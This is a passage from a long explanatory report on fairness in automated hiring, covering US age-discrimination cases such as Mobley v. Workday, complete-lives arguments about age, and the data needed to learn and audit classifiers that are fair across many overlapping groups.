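In the example with 1,000 employees, the 8-point gap at age 50 is about 3.7 standard errors. It would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing all 31 lower age limits, but not after a correction for testing all 496 age bands. The objection about endless subgroups is therefore weaker than it sounds if courts require such a correction, which the Third Circuit did not.

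The burden on employers is harder to dismiss, because they have to plan layoffs without knowing which age cutoff a plaintiff will later choose. K&L Gates warned in *Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees* (2017) that employers would now find it more difficult to define the groups to test. The Eighth Circuit's worry about age-conscious decisions has lost some force because, under *Cline*, decided five years later, an employer can favour the over-50s to close a gap without violating the federal Act. Favouring people in their forties over people in their sixties may still violate it.

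### Age and automated screening in Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US case on age and hiring software has so far used only one age boundary, 40. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every application failed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the suit go ahead in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

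Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. The group covers people who applied from 24 September 2020 onwards, whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and who were not recommended. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether the software disadvantages applicants over 40, has one answer for everyone. In *Karlo*, by contrast, the Third Circuit upheld the decision to break up the workers' joint claim, partly because at least six managers had chosen whom to dismiss.

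Courts disagree about whether job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that they can't, but Lin ruled in March 2026 that they can (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* case page. Private suits matter more now because President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using the disparate-impact theory (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

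More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments. Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, which would make the case more like *Karlo*. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

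Missing ages make any boundary approximate. In a 2025 order, Lin suggested using graduation year as a proxy, at least for finding people to notify. If an analyst assumed that everyone graduates at 22, a 50-year-old who finished a degree at 35 would appear to be 37 and be counted as under 40. Workday's bias tests might help, but in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them.

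### Whether unequal treatment evens out over a life

Some philosophers doubt that age groups deserve the same protection as racial groups or the sexes, wherever the boundaries fall. Most people pass through every age, while few change race or sex. If a society always treats 25-year-olds worse than 45-year-olds, everyone who lives to 45 experiences both treatments. On the complete-lives view, justice depends on what people receive over their whole lives, so inequality between age groups at one moment need not be unfair.

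Axel Gosseries discussed this contrast in his 2014 article *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, along with other unusual features of age, such as its reliability as a proxy for other characteristics. In her 2021 book *Justice Across Ages*, Juliana Bidadanure also gives complete lives a central place but argues that they are not enough.

Suppose all employers select 30 per cent of applicants under 50 and 10 per cent of older ones, and each person applies once in each decade from their twenties to their sixties. Everyone can then expect 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 offers, the same as if the rate were 22 per cent at every age. A system that favours older people, selecting 10 per cent of applicants under 50 and 40 per cent of older ones, gives the same total. The table shows what happens when someone dies early or the rule changes during their life.

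| Applicant | Expected offers |
|---|---|
| Lives through all five decades under any one of the three rules | 1.10 |
| Dies at 50, younger people favoured | 0.90 |
| Dies at 50, equal rates | 0.66 |
| Dies at 50, older people favoured | 0.30 |
| Turns 50 when employers switch from equal rates to favouring the young | 0.86 |
| Turns 50 when employers switch back to equal rates | 1.34 |

Early death is an objection to treating young people badly, because those who die young never reach the better years. But a rule that favours the young gives people who die at 50 more offers than equal rates would, so someone who judges fairness over complete lives can cite early death as a reason to favour the young. The ADEA, by contrast, protects only older workers.

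Unequal treatment by age evens out across birth cohorts only if the rule stays the same for a working lifetime. People who turned 50 just as employers adopted the new rule were disadvantaged by it without having benefited from it, and ended up with 0.86 offers. Any update can change how screening software behaves, so an appeal to complete lives is a poor defence of a particular hiring model. An audit of one year's applicants can't separate the effect of age from that of birth cohort, because everyone aged 55 in that year belongs to the same cohort.

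The remaining objection is that some harms matter when they happen, whatever comes before or after. An offer at 27 doesn't help someone pay the rent at 57. Dennis McKerlie imagined a society of lords and peasants who later exchange places. Their complete lives are equal, but many people still object to the inequality between them at any given time. Bidadanure applies this concern to social standing, arguing that a society can wrong an age group by marginalizing or demeaning its members now, even if everyone eventually gets the same treatment.

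### What each view implies for age bins

Anyone who accepts the argument from arbitrariness should give up age bins but keep studying age, using measures such as the maximal correlation, which compare selection rates without any boundary. Someone who accepts that rules need boundaries can require parity across bins, as long as the classifier also passes when the bins are drawn at other reasonable ages.

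The strict complete-lives view requires equal lifetime totals across birth cohorts, not parity across age bins at any one date. An auditor could observe those totals only after decades. Projecting today's rates forward is quicker but assumes that the rule will last. Adding the concern about early death makes the constraint one-sided, so the young may do better than the old but not much worse.

Bidadanure's position fits a minimum selection rate for every age bin better than it fits equal rates. With a minimum of 15 per cent, rates of 30 per cent for the younger group and 10 per cent for the older group would fail, while rates of 30 and 20 per cent would pass despite the 10-point gap. If inequality between people at the same time matters in itself, as McKerlie argued, rates must be equal across all the bins in every period.

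The complete-lives defence is even weaker for groups that combine age with another attribute. Men do not join the group of women over 60 as they age, so a low selection rate for that group evens out between the sexes only if women do better than men at some other age.

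## How much data it takes to learn a fair classifier

An employer trains its classifier on records of past applicants and then uses it on new ones. A classifier that treats groups equally in those records can treat them unequally among new applicants, and the risk is greatest for small groups.

### Why fairness on the training data may not last

Suppose the employer with 10,000 applicants in five groups wants a true positive rate of 0.8 in every group. The smallest group has 20 qualified applicants. The employer ranks these 20 by score and selects everyone in the group who scores at least as high as the sixteenth. Sixteen of the 20 pass, so the rate on the training data is exactly 0.8.

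The rate among future applicants depends on where those 20 people happened to score. If they scored unusually high, the threshold is too high, and the employer will reject more than a fifth of the qualified people who apply later. In 95 per cent of samples, the true rate for a threshold set this way lies between 0.56 and 0.91. The table shows how the typical error falls as the group grows, if the group remains 2 per cent of all applicants and a tenth of its members are qualified.

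| Qualified people in the smallest group | Size of the group | Size of the whole dataset | Standard deviation of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.091 |
| 80 | 800 | 40,000 | 0.045 |
| 320 | 3,200 | 160,000 | 0.022 |
| 1,280 | 12,800 | 640,000 | 0.011 |

Quadrupling the number of qualified people only halves the error. To reach the last row, the employer needs 630,000 more records if applicants keep arriving in the same proportions, or 12,600 if it can collect records from the smallest group alone.

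Searching for a fair classifier adds another error, because the search favours classifiers that look fair by luck. Suppose the employer has 20 candidate classifiers, each with a true positive rate of only 0.6 in the smallest group. Each has a 5 per cent chance of selecting at least 16 of that group's 20 qualified people in the training data, which would make its rate appear to be at least 0.8. If the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, there is a 65 per cent chance that this happens to at least one of them, and an employer looking for equal rates will choose it.

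### How fast accuracy and fairness improve with data

Agarwal and colleagues analyse both kinds of error for their game between a learner and an auditor. Let n be the number of people in the training data and n_a the number in group a. For most common families of classifiers, they prove that under demographic parity the learned classifier satisfies, with high probability,

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier + 2ν + a term that shrinks like 1/√n

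gap for group a ≤ tolerance + (1 + 2ν)/B + a term that shrinks like 1/√n_a.

Here ν is the precision of the game and B is the cap on the auditor's multipliers. The employer can make the contribution of ν and B as small as it likes by running more rounds, but only more data reduces the last term in each line. Under equalized odds, the size of the group's smallest cell replaces n_a.

The two rates differ because one wrong decision in a group of 200 changes the overall error by 1/10,000 but the group's own rate by 1/200.

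The proof also requires the employer to loosen its tolerance during training. Even a classifier that is exactly fair in the population will show some gap in a sample, so a strict limit on the training data could exclude the very classifier that the employer wants. For demographic parity, the extra tolerance for group a is

C′ × (1/√n_a + 1/√n),

where C′ is at least 2 + √(ln(4/δ)/2), plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the family of classifiers. The guarantee can fail with probability up to (K + 2)δ for demographic parity and (2K + 3)δ for equalized odds.

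With a 5 per cent chance of failure and without the flexibility term, the employer's smallest group needs an extra tolerance of 0.30 for its selection rate and 0.99 for its true positive rate. A tolerance of 0.99 allows practically any classifier, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about equalized odds for a group with 20 qualified members.

These are worst-case figures. Agarwal and colleagues ran experiments on datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, using training tolerances of 0.001 to 0.1, and almost all the methods they compared still removed most of the disparity on held-out data. The theorem is more useful for estimating how quickly errors shrink as the dataset grows than for predicting their size.

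An attribute-blind classifier, which may not use group membership, has a further disadvantage. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy that any algorithm must give up to learn a fair classifier from a finite sample, and these bounds behave differently depending on whether the classifier may use group membership. When it may, the correction that fairness requires stays bounded.

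### Many groups and small groups

Adding groups affects the data requirement in two ways, by dividing people into smaller sets and by creating more rates that could go wrong. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, separates them. For one fixed classifier and one group, the chance that the measured selection rate is wrong by more than t is at most 2exp(−2n_a t²). With K groups, the chance that any of the K rates is wrong by more than t is at most K times as large. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

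t = √(ln(40K)/(2n_a)).

The group's size is outside the logarithm and the number of groups is inside it. The table compares two employers as the number of groups grows. One divides 10,000 people equally among the groups, and the other has 2,000 people in every group.

| Groups | Margin of error, 10,000 people in total | Margin of error, 2,000 people per group | Total people with 2,000 per group |
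|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 20,000 |
| 60 | 0.153 | 0.044 | 120,000 |
| 2,592 | above 1 | 0.054 | 5.2 million |

Going from 5 groups to 60 multiplies the margin by 4.2 when the total is fixed and by 1.2 when group sizes are fixed, so nearly all of the increase under a fixed total comes from the groups getting smaller. If the employer chooses among many classifiers, the logarithm includes their number as well as K, and adding groups has even less effect. With a million candidate classifiers and fixed group sizes, going from 5 groups to 60 raises the margin by only 6 per cent.

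Dividing the same applicants by another attribute creates more groups without adding people, so most real cases resemble the fixed-total column. Overlapping groups are an exception. Suppose the employer records ten yes-or-no attributes, each splitting the applicants in half independently of the others. The 20 single values and the 180 pairs of values from different attributes define 200 groups, each with at least about 2,500 members. If the employer instead combined all ten attributes, it would have 1,024 groups of about 10 people each.

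### Doing nearly as well as the best rule for each group

Large families of overlapping groups make equality hard to learn and sometimes undesirable, so several researchers have studied a different goal. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start from a collection of groups and a set of benchmark rules. The learner must produce one classifier f whose error in every group is close to that of the best benchmark rule for that group:

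error of f in group g ≤ lowest error of any benchmark rule in g + ε, for every group g.

Multi-group learning is harder when groups overlap, because the best rule for women and the best rule for people over 50 may disagree about a woman over 50. If groups never overlapped, the employer could train one rule per group and combine them. It could instead train a separate rule for each combination of memberships, but in the example above that would mean 1,024 rules with about 10 training examples each.

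In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu (2021) give a simple method that builds a list of instructions.

1. Start with the benchmark rule that makes the fewest mistakes overall.
2. Look for a group and a rule such that the rule beats the current classifier in that group by more than a set margin.
3. If such a pair exists, put a new instruction at the front of the list: "for anyone in this group, use this rule". Then return to step 2.
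4. Stop when no such pair exists.

Every new instruction lowers the overall error by at least the margin times the group's share of the data. With a margin of 0.05 and no group smaller than 2 per cent, each instruction lowers the error by at least 0.001, so at most 1,000 instructions can be added to the list.

Under the method's guarantee, the excess error in group g is at most proportional to the cube root of log(|H||G|)/(γ n_g), where |H| is the number of rules, |G| the number of groups, n_g the size of group g and γ the share of the smallest group. Because γ appears in every group's bound, one tiny group weakens the guarantee for all of them.

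Tosh and Hsu remove this dependence with a more complicated algorithm. It pairs every group with every rule and goes through the training data one person at a time. For each person, it uses only the pairs whose group contains that person, and it gives more weight to pairs that have predicted well so far. The final classifier draws a rule at random according to the average weights. Its excess error in group g is at most proportional to

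√(log(|H||G|)/n_g).

Suppose the employer has 1,000 benchmark rules and the 125 overlapping groups formed by sex, race and age bin. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives 0.24 for a group of 200 and 0.04 for a group of 6,000. If there were only one group of 200 instead of 125 groups, it would give 0.19, so the number of groups matters much less than the size of each.

Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that no method can reduce the remaining logarithm below its square root for every problem. They also prove that training a separate rule for each combination of group memberships performs poorly when there are many groups.

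### When each group has a perfect rule

Learning takes much less data if, for each group, some benchmark rule makes no mistakes, even if no single rule is perfect for everyone. In this "group-realizable" case, Tosh and Hsu's bound falls to log(|H||G|)/n_g, which is 0.06 instead of 0.24 for the group of 200.

Their result covers a finite number of groups. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends it to infinite families of groups with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people that the family can divide in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the family is. The method picks any classifier that fits the training data and agrees with some benchmark rule inside each group. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every problem.

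The bound of Ardeshir and colleagues does not depend on the family of groups if the classifier will be evaluated on only one group, chosen independently of the training sample. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) gives sharper results both for this case and for all groups at once. The expected error on a single group chosen this way shrinks like 1/n, while a guarantee for all groups at once requires (log n)/n in general. An auditor who looks for the worst group after seeing the classifier therefore imposes a stricter test than one who chose the group in advance.

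A perfect rule is unlikely in hiring, where two applicants with identical records can turn out differently. Sun and colleagues show that the faster rate still holds under weaker conditions. One condition is that the benchmark set contains the most accurate possible rule for the group and nobody in the group has a probability of being qualified near one half. Their algorithm learns groups that meet the condition at the faster rate and the others at the ordinary rate, without needing to know which groups meet it.

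### How group size enters the guarantee

A guarantee that sets the same limit for every group can be weaker for small groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) limits each group's excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. If that product is at most ε, a group with share γ can have an excess error of up to ε/γ. For the employer's smallest group, a limit of 0.001 on the product allows an excess error of up to 0.05.

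Okoroafor's method works for families too large to list, because it needs only a procedure that finds the best pair of group and rule for a given set of weights. The table shows how much data it takes to bring the excess error below a target τ in every group with a share of at least γ. The figures omit constants, logarithms and factors for the flexibility of the rules and groups, so they are useful only for comparison.

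| Assumption | Data needed grows like | For γ = 0.02 and τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any family of groups with finite VC dimension | 1/(γ²τ²) | 1,000,000 |
| Each person is in at most k groups, and the algorithm can list them | 1/(γτ²) | 20,000 |
| The same, and each group has a perfect rule | 1/(γτ) | 1,000 |

The middle row covers groups defined by combinations of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups if each attribute may also be left open, but each person belongs to only k = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The data requirement grows with log k. Adding an attribute doubles k, which increases log k by only a constant amount. But groups defined by many attributes still have small shares, and γ is outside the logarithm.

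### Why error rates don't fit the goal

Multi-group learning works for losses that average over individuals, such as the share of wrong decisions. Rothblum and Yona point out that it fails for the average of the false positive and false negative rates, the two error rates that equalized odds requires to be equal across groups.

The reason is that one person's effect on these rates depends on which group an auditor counts them in. In a group where a share π is qualified, rejecting someone with score s adds s/π to the error on average, and selecting them adds (1 − s)/(1 − π). The best rule for the group therefore selects everyone with a score above π. Suppose 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of people over 50 are qualified. The best rule for women selects a 55-year-old woman with a score of 0.3, but the best rule for the over-50s rejects her. If many women are in her position, no single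 classifier can be close to the best for both groups, however much data the employer has.

### Guarantees for every possible subset

*Fair for All* (Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) considers an employer that doesn't know which groups matter and wants some guarantee for every subset of people in the data. No deterministic classifier that makes mistakes can treat every subset well, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subset. The paper therefore uses a randomized classifier that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of each person's chance of a correct decision. The logarithm penalizes leaving anyone with a very low chance.

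They prove that if some available rule is perfect for a subset, the classifier's accuracy in that subset is at least the subset's share of the data. No classifier can guarantee more in general. Suppose one rule is right for 2 per cent of people and wrong for everyone else, and the opposite rule is right for the other 98 per cent. If the employer uses the first rule with probability q, accuracy is q in the small group and 1 − q in the large one. Raising q above 0.02 takes the large group's accuracy below 0.98, its share of the data. Maximizing the sum of logarithms gives q = 0.02.

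This guarantee is very weak for a small group, since an accuracy of 2 per cent is far worse than a coin flip. The method can still help when the data don't record group membership, such as sex. In an example with eight job candidates, four of each sex, trait a predicts the right job for one sex and trait b for the other. A classifier that always uses trait a is right for all four members of one sex and two of the other. Choosing between the traits at random gives both sexes an expected accuracy of 75 per cent and leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

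Simpler families of groups allow stronger guarantees. When a straight boundary in the feature space separates a group from everyone else, Krishnaswamy and colleagues aim for accuracy close to the best available for that group, whatever its size. Their theorems for arbitrary subsets cover the people in the dataset, so applying them to future applicants adds the sampling error described earlier.

### Scores that are accurate within every group

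Unlike the approaches above, which concern decisions, multicalibration concerns scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a collection, so that, for example, about 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.3 turn out to be qualified.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have a score of 0.3 and 300 of those 1,000 are qualified, so this score is calibrated overall. If 200 of the 500 men with this score are qualified but only 100 of the 500 women are, the score is 10 percentage points too low for men and 10 too high for women.

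The usual measure of error takes the worst group. For each group it adds up, over all score values v,

(share of the population in the group with score v) × |v − qualified share of those people|.

The women with a score of 0.3 contribute 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Weighting by population share again favours large groups. The employer's smallest group can contribute at most 0.02 however wrong its scores are, so a limit of 0.02 does not restrict it.

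Calibration without groups is easy because the employer can give everyone the same score, the overall share of qualified people. Estimating that share to within ε takes about 1/ε² records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ records, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow like any fixed positive power of 1/ε. That many records are enough and, in the worst case, necessary, even for randomized predictors.

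The extra factor of 1/ε comes from problems in which the learner can't give everyone the same score. The proof constructs a population with about 1/ε types of people, each with a slightly different chance of a positive outcome, and a family of groups that forces the learner to tell the types apart. Estimating the chance for each type takes about 1/ε² records, so the total is about 1/ε³. The family can be small, because the number of groups required for the proof grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

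If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, about 1/ε² records are enough, because the learner can estimate one average for each combination of group memberships. The constant factor can be as large as 2 to the power of the number of groups, so this result helps only when there are few groups.

Three later papers settle what happens with many groups.

- Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show that a deterministic predictor can reach the optimal rate, with about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³ records for |G| groups. Earlier methods with this rate gave randomized scores.
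- Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a weaker goal, in which scores are calibrated overall and the average score in each group matches the group's average outcome. It takes about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) records if scores may be random. Deterministic scores take about log|G|/ε² + (log|G|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3), provided log|G| is at least of the order of log(1/ε).
- Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider predictors of k linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a hospital stay. For any fixed k of at least 2 and under regularity conditions, about 1/ε^(k+2) records are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε.

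The next table gives the values of these formulas at ε = 0.01, using natural logarithms and omitting constants and hidden logarithmic factors. The last column uses the roughly 56 million subgroups that Němeček and colleagues counted in a census dataset.

| Goal | 2,592 groups | 56 million groups |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall, no groups | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized scores | 179,000 | 278,000 |
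| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic scores | 507,000 | 741,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1,079,000 | 1,178,000 |

Multiplying the number of groups by more than 20,000 raises the amount of data needed for multicalibration by 9 per cent. Small groups raise it far more. To guarantee that scores in a group with a 2 per cent share are wrong by at most 0.05 on average, the employer needs ε = 0.001, which makes 1/ε³ a billion. For a group with a 20 per cent share, ε = 0.01 is enough, and 1/ε³ is a million.

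Finding these predictors also takes computation. The algorithm of Noarov and Roth goes through every group, which is impossible for very large or infinite families. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives a method that calls a procedure to search for the worst-treated group instead of listing them all. It takes about d/ε³ records, where d is the VC dimension of the family, compared with about 1/ε³ + d/ε² for a method that can list the groups or a suitable finite approximation. Okoroafor proves that methods making a reasonable number of such searches need the extra records when d is between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε. The same paper shows that for some families, computing the multicalibration error of an existing predictor is harder than learning a good one.

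### Accuracy within groups or equality between them

None of these guarantees makes groups equal. In the earlier example, the employer's score reached a true positive rate of 0.8 in the four larger groups and 0.3 in the smallest, at the same false positive rate. If no available rule does better for the smallest group, multi-group learning will leave this gap in place. Multicalibration allows an even larger gap. If the features don't help predict who is qualified in the smallest group, and a tenth of its 200 members are qualified, then giving every member a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. An employer that selects applicants with scores above 0.2 will then select none of them.

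The main argument for accepting such guarantees is that they never require levelling down, which means deliberately making predictions worse for some groups. Rothblum and Yona warn that equality across a rich family of groups may be achievable only through levelling down or trivial predictions. By contrast, a predictor that gave everyone's true probability of being qualified would be multicalibrated for any collection of groups, so multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy.

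Critics can reply that doing "as well as possible" for a group depends on the features and benchmark rules the employer uses. If the features were designed for the majority, even the best benchmark rule may be poor for a minority, and a classifier that does equally poorly still meets the guarantee. Multi-group learning also lacks the incentive to collect better data that Hardt and his co-authors saw in strict equalized odds, because the benchmark is easy to meet for a group with uninformative features. Like equalized odds, all these methods depend on recorded labels, which may be biased.

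An employer that selects nobody from one racial group fails the four-fifths rule, even if its scores are well calibrated. Multi-group guarantees are therefore a poor replacement for equal selection rates where the law or the employer's own aims require them. They work better when the harm comes from inaccurate predictions, as in medicine, where patients gain little from diagnoses that are equally inaccurate for every group.

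An employer can combine the two goals by learning accurate scores for every group from all its data and then, where the law permits, setting separate group thresholds to bring the rates together. Setting the thresholds still takes data, but under demographic parity the records can be unlabelled. Scoring 1,800 more applicants from the smallest group, without knowing who was qualified, would cut the standard error of the group's selection rate from 0.027 to 0.008. Those applicants would improve the estimate of the group's true positive rate only if the employer trusted the scores to be calibrated within the group, and calibration is hardest to establish when the group is small.

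## How to check fairness across many groups

After training a classifier, the employer can check it on applicants who were not in the training data. The check gives a measured rate for each group, and by chance some of these rates will be higher than the true ones and others lower. Comparing the highest rate with the lowest is therefore likely to overstate the true gap, and the overstatement grows with the number of groups.

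### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a classifier is correct for exactly 80 per cent of people in every group, and an auditor tests it on 100 people from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.04. The table gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies, using the normal approximation. The last column gives the gap if the auditor instead divides 10,000 people equally among the groups.

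| Groups | Expected gap, 100 people per group | Expected gap, 10,000 people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The true gap is zero in every row. With ten groups of 100 people each, an auditor who allows a gap of up to 0.05 will still almost always fail this classifier.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six ways of summarizing differences between groups, such as the distance between the highest and lowest rates and the variance of the rates. Five of the six appear in fairness papers or open-source toolkits. The paper proves that three overestimate the true differences on average, and finds the same for all six in simulations. This happens because the size of a gap can't be negative. If two groups have the same true rate, the measured difference is as likely to be −0.05 as +0.05,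 but the size of the gap is 0.05 either way, so averaging doesn't cancel the errors.

The overstatement also distorts comparisons between attributes. Suppose an auditor uses 5,000 people to test a classifier that is equally accurate for every group, first by 15 age groups and then by 40 languages. The expected gap between the best and worst groups is 0.08 for age and 0.15 for language. The auditor could conclude that the classifier is less fair across languages, when the gap is larger only because the language groups are smaller and more numerous.

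### Subtracting the noise

For the variance, the overstatement has an exact formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors.

An auditor can therefore estimate the second term and subtract it. Suppose five groups of 100 people have measured accuracies of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The variance of these accuracies is 0.00185. The estimate of the second term is the average squared standard error, which is 0.00159 here, using r(1 − r)/n for a rate r measured on n people. Subtracting it leaves 0.00026, so the estimated standard deviation between groups is 0.016, compared with 0.043 before the subtraction. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

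The auditor also needs an interval around this estimate. A common method is the bootstrap, which resamples each group's data with replacement and recalculates the variance. It repeats this many times and reports the middle 95 per cent of the results. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so subtracting the squared standard errors once is not enough. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts 2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n² for each group, which is nearly twice the single correction.

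Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When every group had a true accuracy of 0.8, the true variance between groups was zero. The uncorrected and once-corrected intervals never contained zero, while the twice-corrected ones did in at least 99 per cent of runs. When true accuracy ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true variance in 10 to 15 per cent of runs without correction, 60 to 68 per cent with one correction and 93 to 95 per cent with two.

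They then trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared five races, eight ten-year age bins and the 40 combinations of race and age. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between races and between age bins. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the data were also consistent with no difference. The oldest bin held only about 15 people, or 0.1 per cent of the test data, and many combinations of race and age contained a single person.

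The correction is weakest for groups of one person. A rate measured on one person is either 0 or 1, so r(1 − r) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though these rates are the noisiest. The smallest simulated group had ten members, so the simulations do not test this case.

The variance can also hide a single badly treated group. If 59 groups have a true accuracy of 0.8 and one has 0.5, the variance of the true accuracies is only 0.0015, about as much as sampling noise alone produces when each group has 100 members.

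### How much data it takes to find the worst group

An auditor who cares about the worst-treated group can test the max gap directly. Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, set this up as a choice between two possibilities: either every group has the same rate, or the max gap is at least ε. They proved that if the K groups are equally large and the auditor samples people at random, any reliable test needs a number of people proportional to

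K/ε².

The reason is that the unfairness may affect only one group. Detecting a gap of ε in that group requires data on about 1/ε² people from it, and only one person in K belongs to it. For an error probability of 1 per cent, their bound is about 0.33 × K/ε² people. To detect a gap of 0.05, the auditor needs at least 7,900 people for 60 groups and 339,000 for the 2,592 European subgroups described earlier. These are minimums, and a practical test may need more.

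The bound covers the selection rate and the false positive rate, P(h = 1 | Y = 0). Paes and colleagues call the latter "equal opportunity", a term that normally refers to true positive rates. For false positive rates, the bound counts only unqualified people. The same argument applies to true positive rates, except that the bound then counts only qualified people. If a tenth of applicants are qualified, the bound of 7,900 people for 60 groups corresponds to 79,000 applicants.

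The test becomes unreliable when many attributes define the groups. With 50,000 people, a gap of 0.1 and groups defined by 18 yes-or-no attributes, the bound implies that no test can have an error probability below 45 per cent, which is close to guessing. For an error probability of 1 per cent, the auditor can test at most about 1,500 groups, or ten such attributes.

### Averaging over the worst-treated groups

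Paes and colleagues propose an easier target, conditional value-at-risk, borrowed from finance. The auditor gives each group a weight, ranks the groups by their gap from the average, and takes the average gap over the worst-treated share, such as the worst fifth. The measure equals the ordinary average gap when that share is the whole population, and the max gap when it is a single group.

Their test estimates the variance of the selection rates across groups, without measuring any one group's gap, and reports unfairness if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lum and colleagues correct the same variance for noise. A group contributes to the estimate if the sample includes at least two of its members, because the chance that the classifier selects both is the square of the group's selection rate. A random sample of n people spread over K equal groups contains about n²/(2K) pairs from the same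 group, so 300 people in 1,024 groups form about 44 pairs. The sample contains enough pairs to be useful once n is well above √K, and for a fixed gap and a fixed share the required sample size grows like √K. Paes and colleagues prove that no test based on a random sample can make it grow more slowly when all groups have equal weight.

The test's advantage over the max gap depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. Its guarantee has a second term that grows only like the cube root of K, but also like 1/ε⁴. For a gap of 0.1 averaged over the worst fifth, and ignoring constants, the guarantee improves on K/ε² only above roughly 125,000 groups. The test did better than this in simulations with 1,024 groups. It worked reasonably well with 300 people, while a max-gap test performed poorly at every sample size. But a fifth of those groups had a selection rate of 0.05 and the rest 0.5,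 a far larger disparity than most auditors are looking for.

If the auditor can choose whom to sample, the amount of data needed depends only on the gap and the share, not on the number of groups. The auditor picks groups at random in proportion to their weights and samples two people from each. This works only if no group has a large weight. For a gap of 0.1, every weight must be below a small constant times 0.0001, so there must be well over 10,000 groups. The auditor must also be able to find two members of any group drawn, including the rarest.

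The main problem with averaging is that it can hide one badly treated group. The next table uses the 60 equally large groups formed by two sexes, six races and five age bins. In the first case, the employer selects nobody from one group and 17 per cent of each of the others. In the second, it selects 10 per cent of people in one age bin and 17 per cent of everyone else. The last column is a size-weighted measure explained below.

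| Case | Max gap | Average gap, worst fifth | Maximum subgroup discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 60 excluded entirely | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| One age bin (12 groups) at 10 per cent | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.085 |

The maximum gap is three times as large for the employer that excludes a whole group as in the other case. Averaging over the worst fifth instead reverses the order, and that employer would pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

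### Weighting gaps by group size

Another way to reduce the data requirement is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, as Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018. Němeček and colleagues relate this to the maximum subgroup discrepancy. It compares a subgroup's share of the people the classifier selects with its share of the people it rejects, and takes the largest difference over all subgroups. They prove that, for any one subgroup,

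subgroup discrepancy = (subgroup's share × gap in selection rate) / (overall selection rate × overall rejection rate).

The same subgroup ranks as worst-treated under both measures because the denominator is the same for every subgroup. The two values can differ a lot, especially when a classifier selects few people, so a tolerance for one does not apply to the other.

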